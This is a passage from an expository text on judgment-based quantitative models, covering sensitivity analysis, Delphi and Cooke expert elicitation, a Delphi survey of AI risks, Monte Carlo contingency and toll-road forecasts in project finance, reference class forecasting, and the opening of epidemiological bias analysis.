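A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs or assumptions to see how far the result moves. In the three-item project, raising one item's worst case from 150 to 200 million increases the mean total by 16.7 million, while raising its most likely cost from 100 to 110 million adds only 3.3 million. An estimator with one more hour of the expert's time should therefore use it to ask about the worst case. Oreskes and colleagues value models for answering this kind of "what if" question, because the answers show where more data would help most.

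The ranking of inputs by sensitivity depends on how far the analyst moves each one, and in a judgment-based model those distances are judgments too. If the range for an input is too narrow, the result will look insensitive to that input.

Sensitivity analysis can sometimes settle a decision even when the inputs are uncertain. If the other values are right, the manager who asks whether 300 million is likely to be enough needs to know only whether the worst case is above 120 million per item. At exactly 120 million, the triangles are symmetrical and the chance of staying within budget is 50%. Any higher worst case lowers that chance, so the answer is no. It is much easier to establish that the worst case is above 120 million than whether it is 150 or 200. For the manager who wants a 90% chance of staying within budget, the same analysis shows only that the answer depends heavily on a number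 that nobody has checked.

Analysts can also vary the model's structure, for example by adding an item or linking two costs. But they can test only the alternatives they think of, so an estimator who has forgotten site clean-up will not test what happens if it costs 20 million.

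## Agreement among experts and among models

An estimator who worries about having overlooked something can consult other people or have someone build a second model. Agreement between the answers is a second kind of convergence. The computer draws every trial in a simulation independently, but experts have often learned from the same sources, and some procedures deliberately show them one another's answers.

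### The Delphi method

The Delphi method became known through RAND, a Californian think tank that studied the military potential of future technology. In the first round, a facilitator collects anonymous answers from the experts, usually with reasons. In the second round, the experts see a summary of the answers, such as a histogram, and the unattributed reasons, then revise their answers. Further rounds repeat the process.

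Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, but it gives the facilitator a lot of influence. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that the facilitator has to pass on the important information because the experts never meet. Someone also has to decide when to stop, and Holey, Feeley and colleagues note in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* that the criteria are often subjective.

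Experts' estimates can move closer together without becoming more accurate. Suppose five estimators are asked for the highest possible cost of one item in the three-item project, and the right figure is again 200 million. In the first round they answer 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 million, which gives a standard deviation of 15.8 million. In the second round, each estimator moves halfway towards the same point.

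| Point they move towards | Second-round answers (million) | Standard deviation | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 140, 145, 150, 155, 160 | 7.9 | 150 | 50 |
| The highest answer | 150, 155, 160, 165, 170 | 7.9 | 160 | 40 |
| The lowest answer | 130, 135, 140, 145, 150 | 7.9 | 140 | 60 |

The estimators might move towards the highest answer because the person who gave it described a recent job on contaminated ground, or towards the average only because they dislike standing out. The spread halves either way, so a facilitator who looks only at the spread can't tell whether the panel has learned anything.

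Delphi has nevertheless done well against simpler methods. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi groups outperformed statistical groups, in which people answer once and the researcher averages the answers. Delphi did worse in two other studies and tied in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures.

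These tallies support using Delphi instead of an unstructured meeting. They don't show how large the improvement was, or whether panels whose estimates converge more are more accurate. They also may not apply to specialists' long-range forecasts. RAND's 1968 experiments used students and almanac questions, and Rowe and Wright caution that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original concept. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, an editorial published with their review, remarks that few validation studies exist.

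### What correlated experts are worth

Averaging the answers of several experts reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Let each expert's error have a standard deviation of *σ*, and let the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. Each error then has a shared part with variance *ρσ*² and an individual part with variance (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Averaging *n* experts divides the variance of the individual part by *n* and leaves the shared part as it was:

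variance of the average = *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With *ρ* = 0.5 and twenty experts, the variance of their average is 0.525*σ*². The average of *n* independent experts would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so this panel is only as precise as 1/0.525, or about 1.9, independent experts. Adding more people hardly helps, since a panel of 272 would be equivalent to 1.99 independent experts and no panel could exceed 1/*ρ*, which is two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, twenty experts are equivalent to only about seven independent ones.

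The spread of opinion within a panel reflects only the part of the error that the experts don't share. As their errors become more correlated, the experts agree more closely and their average becomes less accurate. The next table shows this for twenty experts whose judgments each have a standard deviation of 20 million.

| Correlation | Typical spread within the panel (million) | Standard error if the analyst assumes independence (million) | Actual standard deviation of the average (million) |
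|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 19.0 |

In the last row, the analyst would report an average that looks accurate to within a million or two but is typically off by 19 million.

Delphi feedback can raise the correlation further. When the five estimators moved towards their average, they halved their individual differences but kept their shared error of 50 million. First-round answers are worth keeping because the procedure has not yet influenced them.

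Estimating *ρ* requires many questions with known answers, because the answers to a single question can't show whether the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Cooke's method

Questions with known answers are also the basis of the method that Roger Cooke developed, known as the Classical Model. Experts gain influence by having been right on those questions, whether or not they agreed with the rest of the panel. The procedure has five steps:

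1. The analyst finds about ten calibration questions from the experts' own field. Their answers are on record, or soon will be, but the experts don't know them.
2. Each expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value for every calibration question and for the questions that the study is really about.
3. The analyst compares the calibration answers with the true values and gives each expert a calibration score.
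4. The analyst also gives each expert an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, and averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 48 experts had to estimate, as a calibration question, how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200.

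The calibration score depends on where the true values fall. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals with stated probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *s* is the share of the *N* true values that landed in each interval, the analyst calculates:

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The result is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it is larger the more they differ. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The three invented experts below each answered ten questions.

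| Expert | True values below the 5% value | Between 5% value and median | Between median and 95% value | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Emil | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.0007 |

Emil's ranges are too narrow, and Fay's answers are consistently too low. Suppose Emil's narrow ranges give him an informativeness score of 2, while Dora's score is 1. Dora's weight is then 0.83 and Emil's is 0.0036, so in a panel of the two, Emil would have less than half a per cent of the influence. Calibration affects the weights more than informativeness does because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, while halving the width of an expert's ranges only roughly doubles the informativeness score.

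In the last step, the analyst has to average the experts' distributions rather than the end points of their ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities and shows the disagreement.

### How well performance weights have worked

The largest test of the method covers 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions on subjects from volcanoes to food prices. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that about three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Only about one in twenty perfectly calibrated experts would score that low. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate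 with citations or status, so credentials would not have identified the better forecasters.

Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation to test whether the weights help on new questions. They set the weights with 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They did this for every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten questions, and averaged the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, the chance of performance weights winning at least 42 would be about two in ten million.

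The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The difference is small, and for many purposes the narrower ranges are worth it. Equal weights may be the better choice in a safety decision, where a range that misses the truth can do far more harm than one that is too wide.

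Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. When they averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as when they took the median of the performance-weighted distribution. The performance-weighted median therefore reduced the error by about 39%, not the 65% they report. The median of the equally weighted distribution reduced it by about 32%, so most of the gain did not require performance weighting. In the salmonella example, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

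Critics, including Wilson and Winkler, question whether the weights measure a lasting skill, because an expert's score may depend on fatigue, distraction or the particular questions chosen. Cross-validation cannot fully answer this criticism, since a test on two questions has little statistical power. The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, there were 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights.

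Their main reply is a different test. For each question, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers among its members, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If differences in performance were only noise, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences between experts might be mere noise in about a fifth of the panels.

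This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at the calibration questions. It does not show that they are better at the target questions, which have no known answers and are the reason for the elicitation. Inferring the second from the first is fairly safe when the two kinds of question are similar, as when volcanologists judge past and future eruptions, but much less safe when the calibration questions concern next year's AI benchmark scores and the target question concerns human extinction.

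Wilson and Farrow used older studies of this kind to examine dependence between experts. According to Cooke and colleagues, they found very few experts with large error correlations between questions. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary questions in established fields, but it doesn't show how far AI experts share errors about events that have never happened.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI in late 2025. For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people qualified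 to rate each one.

The experts gave their first ratings in September. In October they saw histograms of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary of them, and could revise their ratings. They repeated the process in November, and 214 experts finished all three rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%.

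The information the experts saw changed between rounds, but the published results don't show how much their ratings changed. Stable ratings would be hard to interpret anyway, because the survey came filled in with each expert's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, so other researchers could measure the change.

The final ratings also show less agreement than the word "consensus" might suggest. The study applied consensus criteria only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. Of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". On severity, Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so an average of 21.5% does not mean that most of the panel gave an estimate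 near 21.5%.

The study did not test accuracy. It had no calibration questions, and Saeri and colleagues state that the probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Members qualified through work experience or publications, not forecasting records. Saeri and colleagues also compare the estimates with those on forecasting platforms and find them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak check, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent, and the platform forecasts are themselves opinions about the same future.

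The 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the panel's answers, so it shows roughly how much the average would vary with another group of similar experts. It would narrow with a larger panel, as a simulation's standard error does with more runs. It leaves out any error that the whole panel shares, and there are reasons to expect one. Some members nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, particularly about the risks they specialise in.

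Events up to 2030 will provide some evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, though perhaps not much. If the 18 risks were independent and each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe would be at most 15% (0.9¹⁸). Five years without one would then count heavily against the estimates. But if the catastrophes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 79%, and five years without one would be unsurprising. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated and did not ask for the joint probability. The estimates also assume that nobody adds new safeguards, so if no catastrophe occurs, new safeguards could be the reason.

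### When different models agree

Analysts who cannot test a model against outcomes often compare it with another model. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that confidence in an estimate increases when models built on different assumptions converge on it. When the models diverge, the difference can show which assumptions matter most.

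Whether agreement justifies more confidence depends on how the models' errors are related. Suppose an analyst has no prior view on whether a risk is above a legal limit, and each of two models has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. If their errors are independent, both are right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. With a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, it becomes:

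P(right, given agreement) = (0.49 + 0.21*ρ*)/(0.58 + 0.42*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 75%. With a correlation of 1, it is 70%, the same as for one model alone, because the second model always makes the same mistakes as the first.

The full gain requires the models to be independent given the truth, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, an error in one model does not make the same error in the other more likely. Their outputs do not have to be independent, since two good models will usually give similar answers because both are close to the truth.

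Models that are built differently can still share errors. One estimator could model the three-item project as a sum of costs, and another as a network of tasks with wages and delays. If both ask the same expert about the worst case, both models will inherit the expert's error of 50 million per item. A forecast based on the final costs of similar completed projects would not depend on that expert, and those costs would normally include site clean-up. If that forecast also came out near 330 million, the estimators would have a much better reason to trust their figure. The AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested were also built differently but shared failures, partly because they shared a specification.

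Current AI risk models can share errors from many sources. They draw on a small set of capability benchmarks and a small community of experts. Some use a language model to simulate several experts, whose errors may all come from the same training data. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many existing methods may produce only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Two models that omit the same scenario can agree closely on a figure that is too low.

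One of their proposals is to maintain several models with "slightly different structural assumptions or parameters" and compare or average the results. This is a useful sensitivity analysis, but such models share most of their assumptions, so agreement among them adds little evidence that the shared assumptions are right. They cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its predictive skill and produces calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can measure that skill every day, but for AI catastrophes the weights would have to come from further judgments.

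Jackson and colleagues make a more modest case for agreement on rankings. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still agree that safeguard A reduces it more than B, and B more than C. That may be all a decision-maker needs to choose between them. But three safeguards have only six possible orders, so two models that ranked them at random would agree one time in six. And if both models assume that A blocks a step every attacker has to take, their agreement about A mostly reflects that assumption.

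## Cost and revenue models in project finance

In project finance, lenders finance a company that exists only to build and run one project, and the company repays them from the project's revenue. If a toll road attracts too few drivers to repay the loan, the lenders usually have little claim on the sponsors' other assets. Before lending, they want to know what the project will cost to build and what it will earn. Analysts often estimate both with the kind of simulation that Hertz brought into business in 1964. Construction ends and traffic starts within a few years, so researchers can compare the simulated ranges with the actual results.

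### How a simulation sets contingency and debt

Contingency is money added to a cost estimate for expenses that the owner expects but can't yet assign to a particular item. The owner chooses an acceptable chance of going over budget and reads the matching cost from the simulation's cumulative curve, which cost engineers call an S curve. GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* recommends using the curve to choose "a defensible level of contingency". In the three-item project, a budget at the P90 of 364 million includes 64 million of contingency.

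Suppose that the project is a toll road with that budget. Analysts expect 40 million a year in tolls and 8 million in running costs, which leaves 32 million to pay the lenders. The lenders want this cash to be at least 1.3 times the yearly payment of interest and principal, a figure called the debt service coverage ratio. The largest acceptable payment is therefore 32/1.3, or about 24.6 million a year. At 6% interest over 25 years, that payment supports a loan of:

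24.6 × (1 − 1.06⁻²⁵)/0.06 ≈ 315 million

The sponsors have to supply the other 49 million.

To test the loan, an analyst simulates the traffic and counts the trials in which toll revenue is too low to make the loan payment. The minimum is 32.6 million, or about 82% of the forecast. If the analyst assumes traffic is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10%, the chance of a shortfall in a given year is about 3%. That figure depends entirely on the assumed centre and spread.

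### Expected and actual accuracy

Munshi's *Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis*, an article from the consultancy Independent Project Analysis (IPA), reports that most owners expect the estimate on which they approve a project to be accurate to within 10% either way. In IPA's records, 80% of completed projects cost between 17% less and 42% more than the estimate, a range about three times as wide as owners expected, even though the estimate included contingency.

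These owners used Monte Carlo simulation to set the cost contingency for about 60% of the large projects they approved over the past decade. If the simulations had captured the main risks, projects with vague plans would have received more contingency than projects with detailed ones, because vaguely defined projects overran by more. Munshi found that contingency was no better matched to how well a project was defined when owners used simulation than when they didn't.

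He argues that projects overrun their estimates mainly because of structural error. Planners have not yet defined all the work, and the simulation varies only the items already on the list. He adds that most projects use "fabricated distributions" with no basis in past outcomes, and treat items as independent when most are closely connected.

IPA has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The article ends by promoting an IPA product that sets contingency using the company's database of past projects. Owners may also have chosen simulation for their more difficult projects, which would make a direct comparison of overruns unfair. But this would not explain why contingency set by simulation did not rise when project definition was poor.

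An earlier paper with similar findings, *Exploring Techniques for Contingency Setting* (2004) by Burroughs and Juntima of IPA, compared fixed percentages, expert judgment, simulation-based risk analysis and regression on past projects. Simulation did badly when the scope was poorly defined, and the paper recommended regression as an alternative or a supplement. *Cost Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Estimate Ranging for Inherent Risks* (2022), from the cost engineers' association AACE International, refers to a 2004 study by a benchmarking firm, apparently Burroughs and Juntima's, and describes simulation's effect on funding decisions as "a disaster" when risks such as poor definition were significant.

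The regression method replaces the expert's ranges with a formula fitted to completed projects. Hollmann, in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets*, gives its usual form:

contingency (%) = constant + *A* × scope rating + *B* × complexity rating + *C* × bias rating

The team still has to judge how well defined and how complex its project is. But the constant and the coefficients *A*, *B* and *C* come from actual overruns, so an optimistic team can't remove the typical overrun from the estimate by giving narrow ranges.

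Hollmann also cites IPA research in which simulating the individual lines of an estimate produced a contingency of about 9%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, regardless of the project's actual risks. By his figures, large projects in the chemical process industries needed about 31% for an even chance of staying within budget. Part of this gap may arise because independent errors cancel when an estimate has many lines.

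A platinum plant in South Africa shows how strong this effect could be. *Quantifying risk* (Meyer, 2015) describes a simulation of the cost of the plant's US$62 million expansion. The estimate had 236 cost accounts, and the least certain ones ranged from 15% below to 25% above their estimated values. If all 236 accounts were the same size, had triangular distributions with that range and varied independently, the 80th percentile of total cost would be only about 4% above the estimate. The actual analysis also included 25 specific risks, so its contingency would have been higher.

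The plant's stakeholders had expected a larger contingency. None could produce evidence for a higher figure, so they accepted the simulated one. Meyer attributes their expectation to "gut feel", but the widest ranges in the simulation also came from an engineer's judgment. A record of overruns on the company's earlier projects would have been a better way to settle the disagreement.

The critics of simulation are less independent of one another than the number of their publications suggests. Hollmann runs a consultancy that validates estimates, relies partly on IPA's research, and was the main contributor to the AACE document. He has also studied separate data from 24 Canadian hydropower projects completed between 1974 and 2014, and again found that contingency was too low.

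*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) lists 16 sets of results on mines, railways, roads and other projects, with an average overrun of 34.7%. That average counts a set of seven projects as heavily as one of 1,015. Weighting each set by its number of projects lowers the average to about 21%, still far more than the usual contingency would cover. Most of these studies don't separate simulated estimates from others, so they show how large the errors are but not whether simulation made them worse.

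### Eleven water projects in Sydney

*The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* (Napier and Liu, 2008) provides the most favourable evidence. It examines 11 water projects in the Sydney region, all estimated by the same team. For each project, the team held a workshop in which engineers, managers and the client agreed on ranges for every cost item and on the probability and cost of specific risks. The team then ran the simulation "until convergence", usually for 5,000 trials.

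Napier and Liu report that the final cost of 10 of the 11 projects fell between the P10 and the P90, but their data don't support that count. The next table gives their figures in millions of Australian dollars.

| Project | P10 | P90 | Target or budget | Adjusted final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115.0 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.9 |
| B | 45.0 | 46.1 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| C | 53.4 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
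| D | 4.54 | 4.90 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
| E | 14.19 | 15.07 | 14.61 | 14.72 |
| F | not available | not available | 37.2 | 38.7 |
| G | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| H | 49.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| I | 29.2 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| J | 43.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| K | 51.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 58.3 |

Project F has no range because the researchers could not obtain its model, and Project I finished 2.2 million below its P10. The correct count is therefore nine out of ten. The paper's conclusion also states that only two projects went over budget, both by less than 1%, but Project F was 4% over.

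A range from P10 to P90 should contain the final cost 80% of the time, so it would be a good result if nine out of ten ranges did. A perfectly calibrated team would get at least nine out of ten about 38% of the time, compared with about 5% for a team whose ranges contained the final cost only 60% of the time. If the figures were raw outcomes from independent projects, nine out of ten would therefore be fairly good evidence that the ranges were not much too narrow.

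But Napier and Liu left out projects with numerous and significant scope changes. From the final costs of the remaining projects, they subtracted extra costs caused by risks that were not in the model, on the grounds that these risks were usually very unlikely and unforeseeable. Suppose the three-item project ends up costing 385 million, including 30 million for contaminated ground that was not in the model. The adjusted cost is 355 million, which is below the P90 of 364 million, so the project counts as a success even though the owner has paid 21 million more than the P90.

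Subtracting the cost of missing risks removes much of the structural error that the test should detect. The test then covers only the ranges for the items and risks that the team identified. This is useful for improving workshops, but a lender needs to know whether the total cost will stay within the available funds.

The case for leaving out scope changes is stronger. Cost engineers normally exclude them from contingency, because an owner who decides to build a larger plant is buying something different. But it can be hard to tell a new requirement from work that the planners overlooked. If most overruns come from incomplete scope, as Munshi argues, excluding projects with large scope changes also removes many of the cases in which he would expect the simulation to fail.

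The contracts may also have helped the forecasts come true by influencing spending. Projects A to F were alliances, in which the client and contractors share the risks and work together to keep the cost within a target, usually the simulated P50. The other five projects had budgets at or slightly above the P90, so the model predicted that nearly all of them would finish under budget.

A simulated range can also be too wide because the model ignores managers' efforts to control the project. Williams (2004), in *Why Monte Carlo simulations of project networks can mislead*, points out that managers always act to recover a late-running project, while most schedule models assume they do nothing. If such action also holds costs down, a range that was too narrow for the project's risks may look adequate because the final cost falls within it.

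Liu and colleagues later compared the water projects with two other groups. They found that risk-based estimating had the smallest spread of errors.

| Method | Projects | Average difference from estimate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based estimating | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 |
| Fixed contingency | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 |
| Road authority's hybrid method | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 |

This uses the same 11 projects and adjusted costs, so it is not a second test of the simulations. The average of −3.5% also mixes two kinds of estimate. On average, the six alliances finished 0.3% above their targets, and the other five projects finished 8% below budgets that the team had deliberately set high. The data on fixed contingency came from a survey that 41 of 200 project managers answered, and managers of badly overrun projects may have been less likely to reply.

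Three other studies of simulated project costs use benchmarks that can't show whether the simulation matched the final cost. *Project Risk Costs* uses models from 271 real projects to compare a simpler calculation with Monte Carlo simulation, so it treats the simulation as the standard rather than testing it. Thibault (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Correlation in Modelling Construction Cost Uncertainty*, tests methods against artificial cost data with known correlations. *New Approach to Estimating the Standard Deviations of Lognormal Cost Variables* (2016) validates a method on Taiwanese sewerage projects by how well it predicted whether they would secure investors. Investors may finance a project because they believe an optimistic model, so their support is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Of the four studies, only Napier and Liu's checked the simulated ranges against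 actual project costs, and it adjusted those costs first.

### Traffic on toll roads

Errors in revenue forecasts can be larger than errors in cost estimates. In *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009), Robert Bain analysed forecasts that financiers had received for more than 100 privately financed toll roads. Actual traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

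In the toll road example, the analyst centred the simulated traffic on the forecast and gave it a standard deviation of 10%. The next table shows what happens to the loan when Bain's figures replace those assumptions.

| Average traffic (% of forecast) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that tolls don't cover the debt payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26 | 24% |
| 77 | 26 | 57% |

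The wider spread alone makes a shortfall about seven times as likely. Correcting the average as well makes a shortfall more likely than not. The calculation is rough, because it assumes a normal distribution and applies the average record to one road, whose traffic might also grow after a slow start. Even so, the lenders' 1.3 coverage ratio gives much less protection than it appeared to in the original simulation.

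Forecasts for roads in general have been less biased. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 183 road projects and found that traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast. Still, the forecasts for half the projects were off by more than 20%. In the 25 rail projects they studied, passenger numbers averaged about half the forecast.

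The bias in toll road forecasts may come partly from how governments award contracts. If several companies bid for a road, the one with the highest traffic forecast can offer the best terms and is more likely to win. The winning forecast will tend to be too high even if the bidders' forecasts are unbiased on average. Drivers' willingness to pay a new toll is also hard to predict, which adds to the spread of forecast errors.

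### Forecasting from past projects

Replacing the analyst's assumptions with Bain's record is a simple form of reference class forecasting, a method that the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed from psychological work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. To forecast a cost, the analyst collects similar completed projects and calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate. The analyst then chooses an acceptable chance of going over budget and raises the new estimate by the percentage that only that share of past projects exceeded.

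In 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI set uplifts for road cost estimates of 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. If the three-item project were a British road, its estimate of 300 million would rise to 345 million for an even chance and 396 million for an 80% chance. In the simulation, the 80% level is only about 351 million. Because the uplifts are based on final costs, they don't depend on the expert's worst cases, and they allow for forgotten items such as site clean-up.

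The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* summarises a 2019 review by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy associated with Flyvbjerg. The review covered studies of hydropower dams, buildings, chemical projects and wind farms, which had found the method more accurate than conventional ones. Like IPA, the method's supporters have a product to sell.

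The Australian road authority's record is less direct evidence. Its estimators added 10% to 20% to detailed estimates, a range based on past performance, and checked their figures against historical costs. Projects finished 9.7% under the estimate on average, and Liu and colleagues report that three quarters did not go over budget. This method combines reference class forecasting with fixed contingency, so its tendency to overestimate may come from the fixed ranges rather than the historical data.

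Finding a suitable class of similar projects is often difficult. Napier and Liu point out that a country may never build enough nuclear power plants or large desalination plants for a statistical analysis. Companies may also refuse to share their costs, or share only those of successful projects. Someone also has to judge which projects count as similar. A broad class provides more data but may include projects with very different risks, while a narrow one may contain only a few cases.

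Hollmann objects that the method accepts optimism bias as unavoidable. He argues that companies in the process industries can reduce overruns by defining the work in stages and checking it each time before they commit more money. An uplift based on past averages is no smaller for a team that does this, and it does not show which risk to deal with first. Larger budgets can also increase spending. Hollmann puts the extra cost at 5% to 20% in organisations that habitually overfund projects and spend the excess.

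These are good reasons to study a project's specific risks as well, but not to ignore the record of similar projects. If a simulation puts the 80% level at 351 million and an estimate based on similar roads puts it at 396 million, the estimator should have to explain what makes this road different.

### Current professional guidance

AACE International now restricts the use of estimate ranging, its term for simulations based on ranges for individual cost items. In 2021, it rewrote its older guidance as a draft, *Understanding Estimate Ranging*, to highlight the method's "significant use limitations". Its 2022 document on cost risk, 118R-21, allows estimators to use the method only if the project has a well-defined scope, no new technology and little complexity. A well-defined scope means Class 3 or better, on a scale from Class 5 for early estimates to Class 1 for the most detailed. If there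 are significant project-specific risks, such as bad ground, estimators must not use the method alone.

AACE International warns that, outside these conditions, estimate ranging tends to underestimate contingency, often by a lot. It says every empirical study it reviewed found that the method failed to predict cost growth realistically for poorly defined or complex projects. It accepts that, for small, simple projects, a team's experience can stand in for data.

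Taken literally, these limits rule out the method for many projects that need large loans. Hollmann writes that few process-industry projects reach a true Class 3 before approval, and that most are closer to Class 4. Yet in IPA's data, about 60% of large projects used Monte Carlo simulation to set their contingency at that stage. Some of them may have used better forms of simulation. The objection is to the ranges and what they leave out rather than to random sampling itself, which AACE recommends in several other methods.

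The recommended method depends on how much of the project the planners have defined. For the earliest estimates, AACE International's *Integrated Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Estimate Ranging* (2023) recommends using only a formula fitted to past projects. From Class 4 onwards, it recommends combining such a formula with an analysis of specific risks if poor definition, complexity or new technology remains a significant risk. In a simple example from Hollmann, the formula gives 10% of a $1 million base estimate, or $100,000. The costs of specific risks, each multiplied by its probability, add $50,000, for an average contingency of $150,000.

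The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A Probabilistic Cost Estimation* tells estimators to account for correlation between cost elements. It includes a model that combines a formula for general risks with separate risk events.

In its 2022 guidance, AACE also asks estimators to store information from each risk analysis in a database of past projects. If owners keep each project's original P10 and P90 and later add its final cost, including the cost of risks nobody modelled, they can count how often the final cost fell between the two estimates.

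## Bias analysis and epidemic models in epidemiology

A project's owner eventually learns what the project cost, but epidemiologists rarely learn whether a pesticide caused a group's cancers, because nobody can observe the same people without the exposure. Instead, they compare exposed and unexposed people and report an association with a confidence interval. That interval usually accounts only for random error, the chance differences in who ends up in the study.

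Three kinds of systematic error can also distort the comparison. Misclassification puts people in the wrong group, for example because they forget what they used. Confounding occurs when another cause of the disease, such as age, is associated with the exposure. Selection bias occurs when the people in the study differ systematically from the population of interest. Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying possible bias in clinical and epidemiological studies with quantitative bias analysis* that random error shrinks as datasets grow to millions of patients, but bias remains. Similarly, input error remains when an analyst adds trials to a simulation.

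Quantitative bias analysis estimates how far systematic errors could have shifted a study's result. Its probabilistic form is a Monte Carlo simulation whose inputs describe those errors.

### Correcting a study by simulation

Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. The analyst picks a bias and writes down a formula that turns the observed data into corrected data.
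2. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each unknown in the formula. Epidemiologists call these unknowns bias parameters.
3. The computer draws one value from each distribution.
4. It corrects the data with those values and recalculates the association.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, often thousands of times, and reports the median of the corrected results and the range that holds the middle 95% of them, called a simulation interval.

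For misclassified exposure, the bias parameters are sensitivity, the share of exposed people whom the study records as exposed, and specificity, the share of unexposed people whom it records as unexposed. In a group of *N* people, the recorded number includes the exposed people whom the study caught and the unexposed people whom it wrongly counted. Solving for the true number gives:

truly exposed = (recorded as exposed − (1 − specificity) × *N*)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

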